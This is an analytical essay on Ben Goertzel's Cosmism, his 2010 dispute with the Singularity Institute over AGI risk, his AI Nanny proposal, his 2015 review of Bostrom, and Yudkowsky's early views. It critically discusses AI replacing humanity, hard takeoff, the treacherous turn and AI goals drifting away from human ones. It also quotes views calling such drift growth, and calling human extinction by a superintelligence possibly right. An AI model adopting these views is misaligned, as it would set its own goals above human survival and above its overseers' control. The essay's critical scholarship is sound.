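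But Goertzel then imagines a choice between a static, depressing, fascist world dominated by humans and a joyful, growing, free world without them. He writes that the Cosmist answer is "obviously" the second. He considers humans valuable as sentient beings and complex systems of patterns, but not uniquely important, and if their persistence "violently contradicted higher, broader values, then the values would win".

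Goertzel thinks such a conflict is extremely unlikely, because humans will be too weak beside transhuman minds to do much damage to the joy, growth and freedom of the universe. This forecast makes the chapter reassuring, but his judgement about what should happen if the conflict did arise is a claim about value and would stand even if the forecast were wrong.

Goertzel's two worlds differ in whether they contain humans, but also in whether they are free, happy and developing. This makes the judgement look easier than it is, because most people would dislike a permanent fascist state whoever lived in it. A fairer test, which Goertzel doesn't discuss, would compare a free and happy human world with a somewhat happier posthuman one. If joy and growth simply add up, the posthuman world is still better, but far fewer readers would call that obvious.

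Preferring a world is also different from being entitled to bring it about. I might agree that a city would be better with a different population, but that would give me no right to remove the present one. Goertzel's ban on forcible abolition seems to respect this distinction, but he bases the ban on choice, one of the three values he weighs against each other, and he writes that some balancing will probably always be necessary.

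Goertzel doesn't set out his reasoning in steps, but his preference for the second world, and his remark that the values would win, seem to need something like this:

1. Humanity's successors will have joy, and more of it than humans can have.
2. Joy counts the same in any mind.
3. Humans are not uniquely important.
4. Therefore the joy and growth of other minds can outweigh humanity's survival.

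### Whether the successors would feel anything

The first premise is the easiest to doubt, because a machine might surpass humans at every task and feel nothing. The best-known version of this worry is in Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014). In a competitive economy of digital minds, whatever works best gets copied most. Collections of specialised modules might work better than whole minds, and if consciousness depends on being a whole mind, it could gradually disappear without anybody having decided to remove it. Bostrom called this possible outcome "a Disneyland without children", a civilisation of technological marvels with nobody in it to enjoy them.

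He had been thinking about such outcomes for years, and in October 2004 he announced an essay on them to SL4, a mailing list where Goertzel also debated. In the exchange that followed, *Re: The Future of Human Evolution*, Jeff Medina objected that engineering qualia, the felt qualities of experience, out of a mind gains nothing of value, and pointed out that blind people have no evolutionary advantage over the sighted. If feeling is useful, as sight is, competition would tend to preserve it, but nobody knows whether feeling is useful in this way.

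Goertzel is a panpsychist, meaning he believes that everything that exists has some form of awareness. On this view an AGI cannot lack awareness, since even a rock has a little. He adapts the pigs' slogan from *Animal Farm*: "All entities are aware, but some are more aware than others." Humans also have a "theater" of reflective consciousness, where the different kinds of memory and thought come together, and he considers this one form of universal awareness. In his chapter on emotion, Goertzel adds that joy and woe are universal, and that any intelligent system with limited computing resources is bound to experience them to some extent.

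The panpsychism doesn't help a reader who doesn't share it, and not every transhumanist relied on it. IEET's *Day 2 Morning Liveblogging H+ Summit* records a speaker in June 2010 who attacked "substrate chauvinism", the prejudice that only biological beings deserve rights, but also warned that a machine could pass the Turing test, by conversing like a human, without being conscious. On that view, whether a given successor feels anything is a separate question, and a builder who can't answer it doesn't know whether the first premise is true.

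Even for a panpsychist, the premise requires joy as well as awareness, because a panpsychist thinks rocks are aware too, and that is no reason to replace people with rocks. Some of Goertzel's own examples count against him here. He describes neurological patients who recognise a sensation as pain but don't find that it hurts, and depressed people who judge that things are going well but don't enjoy it. He concludes that ordinary human joy appears when the abstract structure, increasing unity, works together with the brain's emotional centres. A machine could then have the structure without anything that plays the part of those centres. It would have some faint awareness if Goertzel is right that everything is aware, but it might feel no joy.

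Goertzel also expects finite minds to experience woe as well as joy, and a greater capacity for feeling would presumably increase both. The definitions don't guarantee a good balance between the two, which would depend on how people designed the minds and what happened to them afterwards. The first premise is therefore partly a prediction about engineering.

### Equal value and replacement

The second premise is more secure. If a machine feels joy, it is hard to see why that joy should count for less because silicon produces it, just as we don't think a toothache matters less in a foreigner. Comparing amounts is difficult in practice, since nobody has a way to measure increases in unity. Apart from that, many people who would never call themselves Cosmists could agree with the premise.

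The premise does not show that one mind's joy can make up for the loss of another's. Two children may matter equally, but nobody would tell the parents of a dead child that a new and happier one leaves the world no worse off. Equal value is not enough to make them interchangeable. Goertzel's 2004 essay shows that he had already seen this problem, and he introduced choice partly to deal with it.

The third premise could mean that humans are not the only beings who matter, which anyone who objects to animal cruelty already believes. It could also mean that humans have no special reason to care whether humanity survives, which is much more controversial. I can know that my daughter isn't uniquely important to the universe and still be right to save her before a stranger. Goertzel needs the second meaning, or at least needs loyalty to one's own kind to give way when enough total value is at stake,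 but he argues mainly for the first.

Goertzel did feel loyal to humanity. In *Encouraging a Positive Transcension* (2004), he wrote that he had "a very strong personal bias in favor of humanity's persistence" and would never act against his own species. By calling it a bias, he treated it as a fact about himself rather than a reason to preserve humanity. In the same essay, he responded to a friend's complaint that he had left out the value of preserving what already exists. He named this value "Nostalgia" and agreed that he had omitted it, explaining that it was "not all that important to me personally". He liked his family, his pets and his Jimi Hendrix records, and thought he should be free to keep them, but saw no intrinsic value in maintaining the past.

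Someone who sees intrinsic value in keeping what exists can accept the first two premises and still reject the conclusion. For that person, the disappearance of languages, families and the particular ways humans are funny would be a loss, whatever replaced them. The argument therefore holds only for someone who adds up value across minds and gives no independent weight to preservation. Goertzel took that view, with reservations. He offers no proof that others should, and he acknowledges in the book that nobody can prove Cosmism correct.

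### The 2004 essay on Voluntary Joyous Growth

The essay is longer and more exact than the corresponding chapters of the book. Its subject is the "Transcension", a term Goertzel borrowed from the novelist Damien Broderick and used to mean a technological change in the basic nature of life and mind. Goertzel wanted a principle for judging whether such a change had turned out well. He considered several candidates, which differ sharply in how they treat a person who wants to remain human.

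| Principle | What comes first | A human who wants to stay human |
|---|---|---|
| Cosmic Hedonism | Happiness | Has no protection |
| Joyous Growth | Happiness and growth | Has no protection; a better mind may take their place |
| Voluntary Joyous Growth | Happiness, growth and choice, in some balance | Has a claim, which larger gains elsewhere can outweigh |
| Joyous Growth Biased Voluntarism | Choice; happiness and growth settle conflicts | Is safe until their choice conflicts with another mind's |
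| Human Preservationism | Survival of the human race | Is safe, but may not become anything else |

Goertzel valued growth as well as happiness because, if only happiness mattered, the best universe might be a single endless wave of pleasure with no thought in it. He called this the problem of the "universal orgasm". Joyous Growth avoids this problem, but he called it "definitively un-Friendly" because humans are far from maximally happy and are "basically begging to be transcended". He saw that it would permit painlessly annihilating unhappy or unproductive minds and replacing them with better ones. He wrote that valuing choice "gives a disincentive" to do this.

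Goertzel discourages overriding another being's choice but does not prohibit it. He states that free choice for all beings is "not an absolute commandment", and that when two beings' wills conflict, one should side with the being whose choice leads to greater universal happiness and growth. The choices of humans who want to stay as they are will still count, but as one factor "figured" "into the equation".

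Suppose the value of an outcome is *aJ* + *bG* + *cC*, where *J*, *G* and *C* are the amounts of joy, growth and choice, and *a*, *b* and *c* are their weights. (Goertzel speaks of weighting the factors but gives no formula or figures; these are invented.) Suppose also that a million legacy humans refuse to leave some land, that driving them off would take one unit of choice from each, and that choice weighs a thousand times as much as joy. The loss is then equivalent to a billion units of joy, and under this formula the eviction is justified if the newcomers would gain more than that from using the land. Goertzel expects transhuman minds to have joy and growth beyond human reach, so the gain could be enormous. Some of de Garis's Cosmists proposed counting one artilect as equal to a trillion trillion humans, and at that ratio even a very heavy weight on choice would not prevent the eviction.

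The rule for conflicts therefore favours humans' successors, since it gives priority to whoever has the greater capacity for joy and growth, and the successors are assumed always to have it.

Joyous Growth Biased Voluntarism would be somewhat safer, because no amount of joy would justify overriding a choice that interfered with nobody. Goertzel considered it but preferred the more flexible principle, because all the minds in the universe might decide to play video games in private simulated worlds and refuse to grow for the rest of eternity. He accepted weaker protection for individual choice to be able to prevent permanent stagnation. At the end of the essay, he admits to "strong inclinations" towards both Joyous Growth Biased Voluntarism and pure Joyous Growth, which permits painless replacement.

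Goertzel had another reason for leaving humans out of the basic principle. He suspected that an AGI that repeatedly rewrites itself would be more likely to keep abstract goals than specific ones such as "Don't kill humans". He thought Voluntary Joyous Growth might last because joy, growth and choice tend to emerge in many kinds of complex system. This was a hypothesis that he said experiments on simple self-modifying programs should be able to test. If he was right, builders might have to rely on general values, even though those values might not be enough to keep humans alive.

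The 2004 essay also describes what Goertzel called the "Tao of Speciecide", the beauty of a species that recognises its time has come and ends itself gracefully. He immediately explains that he is being "intentionally outrageous" and doesn't want humanity to do this, though he also writes that he doesn't know whether humanity's survival is "best" in a general sense. The 2010 chapter on extinction leaves this idea out, takes a gentler tone and emphasises voluntary transformation, but his underlying judgement had hardly changed. In 2004 he considered a legacy of voluntary joyous growth "a lot more important" than whether the human race continued for millions of years, and in 2010 he would still put his values ahead of human survival.

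### Consent to being transformed

The earlier essay is stricter about consent than the book. Goertzel doubted that anyone could promise people a continued life on Earth as it is, and he saw three ways to proceed. The builders could lie and make the promise anyway, try to persuade people that the risk was acceptable, or go ahead against most people's will. He chose persuasion because it respected humanity's free choice, and he hoped that education would persuade a majority. De Garis never went this far in seeking consent, though a majority vote would still expose everyone who voted no to the risk.

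The book treats consent mainly as the individual's decision about his or her own future. Goertzel predicts that the vast majority will choose to become transhuman once they can, and asks for respect for those who don't. Amor Mundi's *Using Technology to Deepen Democracy* (2007), a post on a blog critical of transhumanism, called for "informed, nonduressed consent" to changes of this kind. The choice Goertzel predicts may be neither informed nor free of duress.

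Nobody can be well informed about becoming something that, on Goertzel's own account, humans can't comprehend. People make similar choices on a smaller scale, such as becoming parents without knowing beforehand what it is like. But they can at least ask other parents, while the first people to leave the human condition couldn't ask anyone who had already done it.

Goertzel thinks any guarantee of human well-being after the change will be "bloody hard to come by". He thinks it more feasible to come close to guaranteeing a peaceful "controlled ascent" for those who want to increase their powers gradually. People who stay human would therefore have less assurance of their well-being than those who become transhuman, and many would presumably choose to change out of fear, and so under duress. In a chapter on a possible "global brain" that links people and machines, he says that joining would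 be optional, but that nearly everyone would join and the brain would influence everything people did, even if they had no implants. If so, it is difficult to say what would count as declining to join.

Goertzel also considers whether the person who consents is still there at the end. He imagines changing by 1% a year for a billion years. If each year's change fell at random across the mind, about 37% of the original would be left after a century and less than a hundredth of a percent after a thousand years. He argues that this needn't amount to death. If a mind changes smoothly and feels at each stage that it is preserving itself, that feeling and the actual continuity of its "mind-stuff" are "continuity enough". For the same reason, he favours uploading a brain one neuron at a time. He thinks changing too fast would be like one mind dying and another being born in the same vehicle, and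 he has the same doubt about loading ten years of mathematical training into a brain at once.

This is a better treatment of the problem than de Garis's. He had argued, on the basis of processing speed alone, that a child with an artilect's circuitry in its skull was no longer the same child. In Goertzel's view, the mother in that story does wrong only if she makes the change too quickly. This view also fits his definition of growth, because a self that is replaced hasn't grown.

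The criterion is rather permissive, though. A man whom a cult converts over ten years may feel like himself every day, and his old friends may still reasonably say that they have lost him. Each step also needs fresh consent from a person whom the previous steps have changed, perhaps in ways that make the next step more attractive. Goertzel accepts that keeping continuity can slow development. He imagines one group of minds that gives it up and becomes "amazingly advanced" very quickly, while another keeps it and advances slowly. He would let each mind judge the trade-off for itself. But if the fast group ends up with all the power, its choice will also have determined much of what happens to the slow group.

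### "Obsolete the dilemma"

Someone once asked Goertzel whether he would stop working on AI if he knew that developing it would directly harm a massive number of people. He answered that a path to AGI that necessarily led to mass destruction was "probably a suboptimal path", that we could find a better one, and that we should "Obsolete the dilemma!" De Garis had earlier said, in answer to a similar question, that one side of him would carry on.

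One of Goertzel's main practical principles in the book is that when two good things conflict, people should use a change in technology or perspective to remove the conflict. Reliable contraception, or the ability to raise an embryo outside the womb, would remove much of the conflict over abortion. Meat grown in a laboratory would let people eat steak without killing cows. Centauri Dreams' *Transhumanism and Adaptive Radiation* (2015) describes the general idea as loosening constraints so that people no longer have to choose between mutually exclusive alternatives.

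This is good advice for an engineer, and de Garis would have benefited from some of it. The advice is to look for a safer design before deciding how many deaths are acceptable, and it implies that the builder should abandon a path once he sees that it leads to mass destruction.

This reply falls short because the question was what to do if the harm is certain, and Goertzel answers that there will probably be another way. If nobody has found the other way yet, the builder must either wait or go on, and the principle doesn't tell him which. Goertzel's own example of poverty shows the problem. He asks himself why he doesn't send most of his income to starving children in Africa, admits that his reasons include "plain old selfishness", and says he is never quite sure that his choice is right. He is sure that advanced technology should end material scarcity and make the question obsolete. Perhaps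 it will, but the children who are hungry now need food before then, and he has chosen not to send them most of his income.

Goertzel answered the choice between the two worlds directly, in favour of the one without humans. He left open what a builder should do in the more likely case where some harm is probable, a safer method might exist, and looking for it would take years that a rival might use to get ahead.

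### Who protects legacy humans?

In the extinction chapter, Goertzel writes that Cosmism advocates "not allowing" legacy humans to diminish the joy, growth and choice of others. This is reasonable if he means people who bomb laboratories. But legacy humans could diminish these things merely by existing, since they take up land, energy and matter that another mind could use. Goertzel asks for respect for their choices and opposes force, but he names no court, treaty or guardian that could make a far more powerful mind comply.

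Goertzel relies on two expectations. The first is that humans will be too weak to disturb anyone, which removes one motive for attacking them but also leaves them unable to defend themselves. The second is that there will be plenty for everybody. In the eighth of the Ten Convictions, technology makes abundance available to all minds who want it, and new systems of self-regulation keep the creation of minds from exhausting the cosmos. This depends on the universe not becoming "full", which in the 2004 essay means that every bit of mass-energy is already part of something that somebody wants to keep. Growth and preservation would conflict only then, and he would choose growth, but he doubted that the universe would ever be full. Cannon (2010), in *Brief Comparison of Cosmism and Transfigurism*, expected new scarcities to emerge. A simple reason to expect them is that minds able to copy themselves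 can multiply faster than anyone can reach new stars.

Some of Goertzel's other principles contain exceptions that would matter a great deal here. *How Should Society Be Structured?* (2009), the blog draft of his chapter on society, includes the principle of helping everyone "except where the imposition on individuals is tremendous", and whoever has the power would presumably decide what counts as tremendous.

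In his 2004 essay, Goertzel described a possible guardian, an idea that remained in 2010 only as the question about a babysitter. The guardian would be an AGI somewhat cleverer than humans and built not to improve itself. It would watch over the Earth, prevent anyone from developing dangerous technology, and otherwise leave people free to live as they liked, perhaps in small city-states of the like-minded. Goertzel called it "AI Big Brother" and disliked it because it would restrict growth and choice, but he thought it might be the best option if self-improving AGI looked too dangerous.

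In "We Versus Us", Goertzel discusses the people who would resist. Some readers of the draft had complained of hippyish idealism in a world full of people who want to bomb and imprison one another. He grants that one must sometimes fight and that he can't rule out the war de Garis predicted. Ray Kurzweil, the inventor and futurist, had quipped that such a war would be short because one side would have all the good weapons. Goertzel sees some truth in this but points out that opponents of technology might ally themselves with a well-armed splinter group. He expects technology to eventually make the conflict between growth and preservation obsolete, though the path there "might not entirely be pretty". He cites the early mammals as a precedent, since they struggled day by day while they were "obsoleting the old order". The precedent is encouraging if one identifies with the mammals, but humans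 who stay human would be in the position of the old order.

Goertzel's deeper reply is that there is no real enemy, because the good and bad in human affairs are aspects of one human nature, so "it's never really 'Us versus Them', it's always 'We versus Us.'" This is sound advice against hatred, and he then quotes a punk band to the effect that the other side doesn't see things that way. It offers less to the people on the losing side, whose interests remain their own even if they and the winners belong to the same cosmos.

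At a Humanity+ meeting at Harvard in June 2010, Goertzel described the prospect of a global brain and AIs far beyond human intelligence as scary but not bad, according to The New Atlantis (2010), whose reporter was plainly unimpressed by the event. Someone in the audience shouted that the AIs might decide to wipe us out like parasites. Goertzel replied that we would still be part of them, and another voice called out, "What you mean 'we,' human?" His reply might well have been true for people who had gradually become transhuman, but legacy humans would not be part of the AIs and would need some other assurance.

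## Goertzel's reply to the Singularity Institute, October 2010

Three months after *A Cosmist Manifesto* went on sale, Goertzel discussed the dangers of AGI at length in his blog post *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)* (2010), which IEET also published.

The quarrel apparently started on 10 October, when Goertzel wrote in a funding appeal that 33 people with about $25 million could probably build an "AGI toddler" in five years, using a design he had been refining since about 1996. People influenced by the institute then left many comments on a post about his project. Some told him that they hoped OpenCog would fail, and that creating AGI without a proof of its Friendliness was essentially the same as killing everyone. One compared it to committing the Holocaust.

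Goertzel had been the institute's Director of Research, but OpenCog was the only research he directed there. His relationship with the institute weakened after Michael Vassar replaced Tyler Emerson as its leader. When the institute decided that OpenCog was outside its focus, Goertzel gave up the title and stayed on as an adviser. Someone from the institute wrote on LessWrong, the forum Yudkowsky had founded, that Goertzel had never drawn a salary from the institute and had long opposed its ideas.

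### The four premises

The "Scary Idea" is Goertzel's wording of the institute's warning that AGI without a provably safe design is "highly likely" to cause an "involuntary" end to the human race. He agrees that AGI could wipe out humanity, and thinks nanotechnology, biotechnology and narrow AI could too, but he disputes that extinction is "highly likely". The human race would also end if everyone chose to become posthuman, but the word "involuntary" excludes that kind of succession, which he hoped for.

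Goertzel complained that he had never seen the institute's reasoning laid out clearly, although he had at least skimmed everything Yudkowsky had written on the subject. He therefore put together a four-premise argument from things the institute's supporters often said, and granted that it made sense if one accepted the premises.

The first premise is that a mind picked at random from all possible minds would almost certainly not care about humans. Goertzel finds this "reasonably plausible" but isn't convinced, because he thinks great intelligence might bring a sense of connection with the universe that discourages crushing other sentient beings. He is no more certain of this effect than of its opposite.

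In the LessWrong discussion *Ben Goertzel: The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea* (2010), commenters objected to Goertzel's suggestion on the grounds that human psychopaths are often intelligent and have no empathy. One man defended it by arguing that an AGI would benefit more from cooperating with people indefinitely than from destroying them for a quick gain. When asked how much empathy he had for an *E. coli* bacterium, he replied "zero", since a bacterium can't cooperate with him. This undermines most of his case, because the worry is that humans will have just as little to offer an AGI.

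Another commenter appealed to comparative advantage, the economic principle that someone who is better at everything can still gain by trading with someone weaker. But the principle only shows that trading is better than ignoring the weaker party. An AGI might instead be able to take humans apart and make something more productive out of the material.

The second premise is that human values are fragile, so that an AGI with roughly human values could soon lose all respect for them. Goertzel doubts this. He thinks human values are "fairly robust" because they already take many forms and have changed a lot over time.

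The third claim is that a hard takeoff is fairly likely once AGI reaches a certain level, and that humans would have little hope of stopping it. Goertzel thinks a hard takeoff is possible but can't estimate the odds with any confidence. He thinks one is very unlikely before an AGI has obviously matched a highly intelligent human, and he expects somewhat gradual progress until then. That would give people some warning, but he doesn't explain how they would use it to stop a takeoff.

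According to the fourth premise, a hard takeoff that starts from an AGI without a provably Friendly design will very probably produce a machine that doesn't respect humans' right to exist. Goertzel has no "strong sense of the probability" here either. He expects it to depend on features of the AGI that researchers will identify only by experimenting.

Goertzel says, then, that he doesn't know whether the two most important premises are true. He is right that showing a disaster to be possible doesn't show it to be likely, and his uncertainty is enough to reject "highly likely", but it doesn't show that the risk is small. Suppose, using invented figures, that a hard takeoff has a 30% chance of happening and, if it happens, a 30% chance of killing everyone. AGI would then have a 9% chance of ending humanity by this route alone. Few people would knowingly accept that risk, though nobody would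 call it highly likely.

As in the Manifesto, Goertzel argues that holding back is also dangerous, because people die every day of diseases that AGI might cure. He answers the Holocaust comparison by joking that anyone who holds back from beneficial AGI out of speculative fears is "killing my grandma". The joke reflects a serious comparison of risks. For example, a 9% risk from AGI could be worth taking if humanity had a 20% chance of destroying itself without AGI, but Goertzel gives no figure for either risk.

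Goertzel says he is more worried about "nasty humans" misusing early AGI than about hard takeoffs. But he adds that such people might hastily create a superhuman AGI that does terrible things of its own accord. At least one LessWrong reader had always considered this part of the Scary Idea.

### Proof or experiment

The Singularity Institute wanted a proof of safety before anyone built advanced AGI. Goertzel doubted that anyone could produce one. He argued that a proof about a computer program applies to the real world only if its assumptions about physics are correct, and physicists sometimes revise those assumptions. He added that aliens might be waiting for us to reach an IQ of 333 to eat us, and no proof could rule that out. These objections apply equally to proofs about aircraft software, which engineers still find useful.

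His other two objections are better. A proof of safety needs a precise goal, and nobody knows how to turn the everyday idea of safety into mathematics. He also suspected that any highly intelligent system running on a realistic amount of computing power would have to be somewhat unpredictable. He had sketched a design called GOLEM that he thought might be provably safe, but it would need an impractical amount of computing power.

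If Goertzel is right, the institute's research programme will fail, but that won't make AGI any safer. A LessWrong commenter pointed out that having no course known to be good isn't a reason to take one that isn't known to be good. Others thought there were many options between a complete proof and hoping for the best. One of them warned that too much rigour would let a less careful team finish first.

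Goertzel proposed instead that researchers build early systems, such as artificial toddlers, video game characters and robot maids, and study their ethics as well as their thinking. The researchers would develop a theory of AGI from the results. Humanity would then decide together whether to build superhuman AGI, pause, or create an "AGI Nanny" to prevent disasters.

This is how engineers normally make things safe, and some programmers on LessWrong were astonished that anyone would object to testing. Others replied that an AGI capable of a hard takeoff might begin one during the test. If progress is gradual, as Goertzel expected, early systems won't be capable of one, but his plan also depends on what people learn from weak systems holding for strong ones. Bostrom later described a reason it might not, the "treacherous turn", in which a weak AI cooperates because it is weak and stops when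 it no longer needs to.

In 2015, Goertzel proposed experiments on AIs below human level to find out when they turn on their makers. Such experiments could show which designs are prone to treachery. Finding no treachery would be less informative, because the system might not yet be strong enough to gain from it.

The last step also raises a difficulty, because Goertzel lists a pause as one of humanity's options but writes at the end of the post that the human race will not voluntarily halt technological progress, whatever he or anyone else does. Pausing AGI alone would be easier than halting all technological progress, but he doesn't explain why it would be feasible if the larger halt isn't.

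### Does the post fit the Manifesto?

Nearly all of the post is about likelihood. Goertzel writes only two things about value: that he certainly doesn't want to see the human race wiped out, and that he would like people to be able to keep their "good old fashioned humanity" if they wish. Nothing in the post suggests that, in a book published the same year, he had put higher values above human survival if the two came into violent conflict.

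The two texts are compatible, however, because a person can sincerely want humanity to survive while ranking other things above it. Goertzel opposed forcible transformation in the book too, and thought such a conflict extremely unlikely. In the post he presents human survival as something he would personally like, and in 2004 he had called such a wish a personal bias.

Goertzel had not abandoned the book either. Three weeks after the post, he gave an online talk about transhumanism and spirituality with the Manifesto as its background, and he discussed forming a "Confederation of Cosmists". The book's outlook also appears briefly in the post, where he says it is highly likely that once people have linked their brains with advanced AGI, old human ideas such as Friendly AI will seem "extremely limited and ridiculous".

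In the post, Goertzel goes further than the book by writing that anyone who fully accepted the Scary Idea should not work on practical AGI projects, or even publish theories about how to build AGI. He seems to agree that a high probability of involuntary extinction would be reason enough to stop. De Garis did not, since the "cold Cosmist side" of him would have carried on. Goertzel may only have been spelling out what his critics' view implied, but he doesn't question the inference, and someone who thought splendid successors made up for extinction would have.

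The most likely explanation is that Goertzel held one position and showed his critics the part that answered them. They had accused him of being about to kill everybody, and he replied that he probably wouldn't and didn't want to. This was also the more prudent part to show while he was looking for $25 million. He did not tell them how much human survival would count for him if he was wrong about the odds.

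### Reception on LessWrong

Readers disagreed about whether the institute had ever made its case properly. One found it odd that Goertzel had needed to reconstruct the argument, since his version matched what that reader had seen on the site. But when others asked for a link to a single, well-organised statement of it, the closest anyone could offer was a 44-page paper by Yudkowsky, and the person who looked through it did not find the argument. A few days later, *What I would like the SIAI to publish* asked the institute to state its reasoning mathematically, with its probabilities. So Goertzel's complaint was at least partly justified.

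His appeal to authority was weaker. He had written that most knowledgeable futurists familiar with the institute's views also rejected the Scary Idea, and named Hanson, Bostrom and Kurzweil. A reader asked for evidence about Bostrom. Somebody cited an earlier paper in which Bostrom urged caution about superintelligence, but Goertzel urged caution too, so this didn't settle whether Bostrom thought that projects like OpenCog would *probably* end the human race unless somebody first worked out how to make AGI Friendly.

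In *Superintelligence: Fears, Promises and Potentials*, a long review of Bostrom's book, Goertzel (2015) wrote that Bostrom had presented the Scary Idea "more rigorously and soberly than anyone" directly involved with the institute. He did not mention that he had once counted Bostrom among its opponents. He observed that Bostrom never states outright that extinction is probable, but suggests it through his tone and choice of topics.

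The clearest dispute over values in the discussion began when a reader wrote that he was "not particularly tied to a human future". He preferred an AGI that was friendly to humans, but he was willing to create one that killed everybody, including himself, if it surpassed us. He compared this to dying in childbirth. Another reader answered that this mother would take the whole human race with her, including other people's children, and that he had not realised anyone thought this way. Goertzel's post does not express anything like the first reader's view.

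### The AI Nanny

The Nanny was a new name for the guardian Goertzel had described in 2004, and he devoted a journal article to it in 2012. As he summarises the proposal in his review, the Nanny would protect humanity from its own dangerous technologies for a time, while more advanced AGI emerged at a measured pace. Goertzel admits that it would be a kind of police state. He thinks it would be unlike any in history if it were compassionate and also put an end to material scarcity. (That same year he debated the institute's director, Luke Muehlhauser, in *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1* (2012), which begins with their agreement that involuntary death is bad and that humanity is on a risky course.)

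The proposal shows that Goertzel took the danger seriously, since someone who welcomed succession on any terms would have no reason to delay it. But he had told the institute that much of what the proposal requires was out of reach. A machine able to stop every dangerous project on Earth would have to be trustworthy before anyone switched it on, and its makers would have no proof that it was. The 2004 version was not supposed to improve itself, which would help because its makers could at least keep studying the same machine, but it would still have power over everyone while they did.

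Goertzel noticed a similar problem in *Will Decreasing Scarcity Allow us to Approach an Optimal (Meta-)Society?*, which he posted in December 2010. He imagined a world of small, self-governing city-states under a weak central government that would prevent them from invading one another or imprisoning their inhabitants. People who wanted to remain human could presumably live in some of them. But he conceded that the arrangement would work only if superhuman AI chose to respect it, and suggested that a benevolent AI might itself act as the central government.

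### The 2015 review

By 2015 Goertzel accepted more of the institute's reasoning than he had in 2010. He summarised the view that Bostrom and Yudkowsky shared in six steps:

1. Superintelligence is very likely possible.
2. Machines that improve themselves are a very likely route to it.
3. Humans will usually find it very hard to predict where such a machine is heading.
4. Even if it starts with human-friendly goals, it will probably abandon them eventually.
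5. It will most likely end up with goals that have little in common with human values.
6. Quite likely, this will be the end of the human race.

Goertzel tended to agree with the first four points and partly with the fifth. He disagreed mainly with the sixth. He also expected the change to be fairly quick, with well under 16 years between human-level AGI and a transformed world.

Goertzel directs much of his case at Bostrom's "orthogonality thesis", which holds that a mind of any intelligence can in principle have almost any ultimate goal. He replies that, in principle, your head could spontaneously turn into a three-headed robot chicken with a passion for Chairman Mao, and nobody worries about that. He argues that what matters is which minds people will actually build, and that because people will engineer and teach these minds, neither the minds nor their descendants will be random.

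This is a good answer to anyone who argues from the number of possible unfriendly minds. It is less reassuring about the minds people build, because ordinary software isn't random either, and it regularly does things its programmers didn't want. The answer also fits badly with the fourth step, which Goertzel accepts. If an AGI will probably abandon the goals it started with, careful teaching may protect people only for a while.

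He also rejected Omohundro's argument about self-preservation and resources, which Bostrom shared. He compared it to a dog assuming that future super-dogs will mainly want meat and sex. If AGIs did compete for power, he thought the winners would be those willing to create successors very different from themselves. But then the machines with power over humans would be those that had cared least about preserving anything. Goertzel doubted that this competition would happen. He thought advanced AGIs might go somewhere humans can't detect and leave us alone, but he admitted that we can predict this no better than ants can predict what a human civilisation will do to their colonies.

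In 2010 Goertzel had declined to estimate the danger. Now he wrote that the odds of AGI killing everyone were "not that high", and that the odds of it saving people from terrorists with other advanced technologies were "pretty high". He called these subjective estimates and said he could not prove his intuition. For similar reasons he opposed Bostrom's idea of a tightly controlled international project and preferred open-source development. Dictators or terrorists could copy open code, but he expected them to make slower progress than the worldwide community of researchers.

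Goertzel gave value more prominence in the review than in the 2010 post. Bostrom had written that in a fast takeoff the game would be lost before anybody noticed. Goertzel asked, "What is the game?" He also asked why anyone should think of creating the next generation of minds as a contest of "Us versus Them". He preferred "open-ended intelligence", an idea he took from the researchers David Weinbaum and Viktoras Veitas. On this view, a mind develops partly by outgrowing its goals, as a child does, so an AGI that kept its original goals forever would not develop at all.

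This helps explain how he could accept the fourth step so calmly. The institute sees an AGI's drift away from its human-friendly goals as the failure that Friendly AI is meant to prevent, while Goertzel sees it as an example of growth, one of the three values of the Manifesto. He wanted people to take part in this growth so that they would "genuinely feel we are part of what is to come". His estimate of the danger and his view of what would be lost are therefore harder to separate in 2015 than in 2010.

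Goertzel separated personal goals, goals for humanity and "Cosmist goals", which concern spreading values such as life, joy and growth through the cosmos. He placed Bostrom's book in the second group. He credited Bostrom with seeing that a person alive today has a strong reason to want AGI in 2030 rather than 2300, but that the delay may hardly matter for humanity as a whole. This weakens the argument about his grandma, because the benefits of hurrying go largely to people now alive, while extinction would also deprive humanity of its whole future. Goertzel replied that humanity might not survive the delay without help from AGI.

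Goertzel then argued that, for people with realistic amounts of influence, the conflict between human and Cosmist goals "largely disappears". He reasoned that both goals depend on civilisation getting through the next few decades without destroying itself, so people pursuing either should develop AGI thoughtfully. This is plausible for the near future, but the goals would conflict again once posthumans no longer needed humans and had other uses for the Earth. In that case, the Manifesto favoured the higher values.

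## Eliezer Yudkowsky's change of mind

Yudkowsky, whose followers Goertzel was answering in 2010, had himself set out to build AGI in the 1990s. He was in more of a hurry than Goertzel ever was, and at times he valued the arrival of superintelligence above human survival.

Yudkowsky grew up trusting technology. In *Raised in Technophilia* he recalls his father saying that the present system would have outlawed the automobile to protect the saddle industry. Later he read a passage in which the novelist Vernor Vinge wrote that creating minds greater than ours would be a "singularity" in human history, beyond which nobody could foresee anything. In the 1998 post *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams*, he remembered thinking, "I now know how I will be spending the rest of my life". In November 1996, when he was seventeen, he used *Sites* (Yudkowsky, 1996) to announce a web essay that offered humanity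 an "Interim Meaning Of Life": "Get to the Singularity as fast as possible!"

### Superintelligence before survival

Yudkowsky (2000), in *The Plan to Singularity*, explained how he meant to bring about the Singularity. Programmers would write a "seed AI", less intelligent than a human at first, which would redesign itself and then use the intelligence it had gained to redesign itself again. He wanted it finished by 2010 and preferably by 2005, because he expected nanotechnology, the building of machines atom by atom, to lead to a war that could kill everybody.

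Yudkowsky defined success as the existence of at least one mind beyond the human level with enough power to prevent catastrophe and take the next step. He defined failure as any event that destroyed all intelligent life in the solar system, so that the Singularity could never happen. Taken literally, these definitions would let a superintelligence kill every human without the plan having failed, though he added that billions of deaths "would probably count as at least a partial failure", since most of his allies wanted to share the Singularity with as many people as possible.

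Yudkowsky (2000) was more explicit in *The Singularitarian Principles*, revised in April 2001, where he considered what to do if we somehow knew that any superintelligence would exterminate humanity. He called this the "Shiva-Singularity" and thought all of humanity might still share it as a goal, because "dying in the creation of something better" seemed less pointless than dying of old age or in a nanotechnological war. He wrote that if superintelligences broke people up for spare atoms, perhaps "the superintelligences are right and we are wrong", and humans clever enough to understand the issues would agree and kill themselves.

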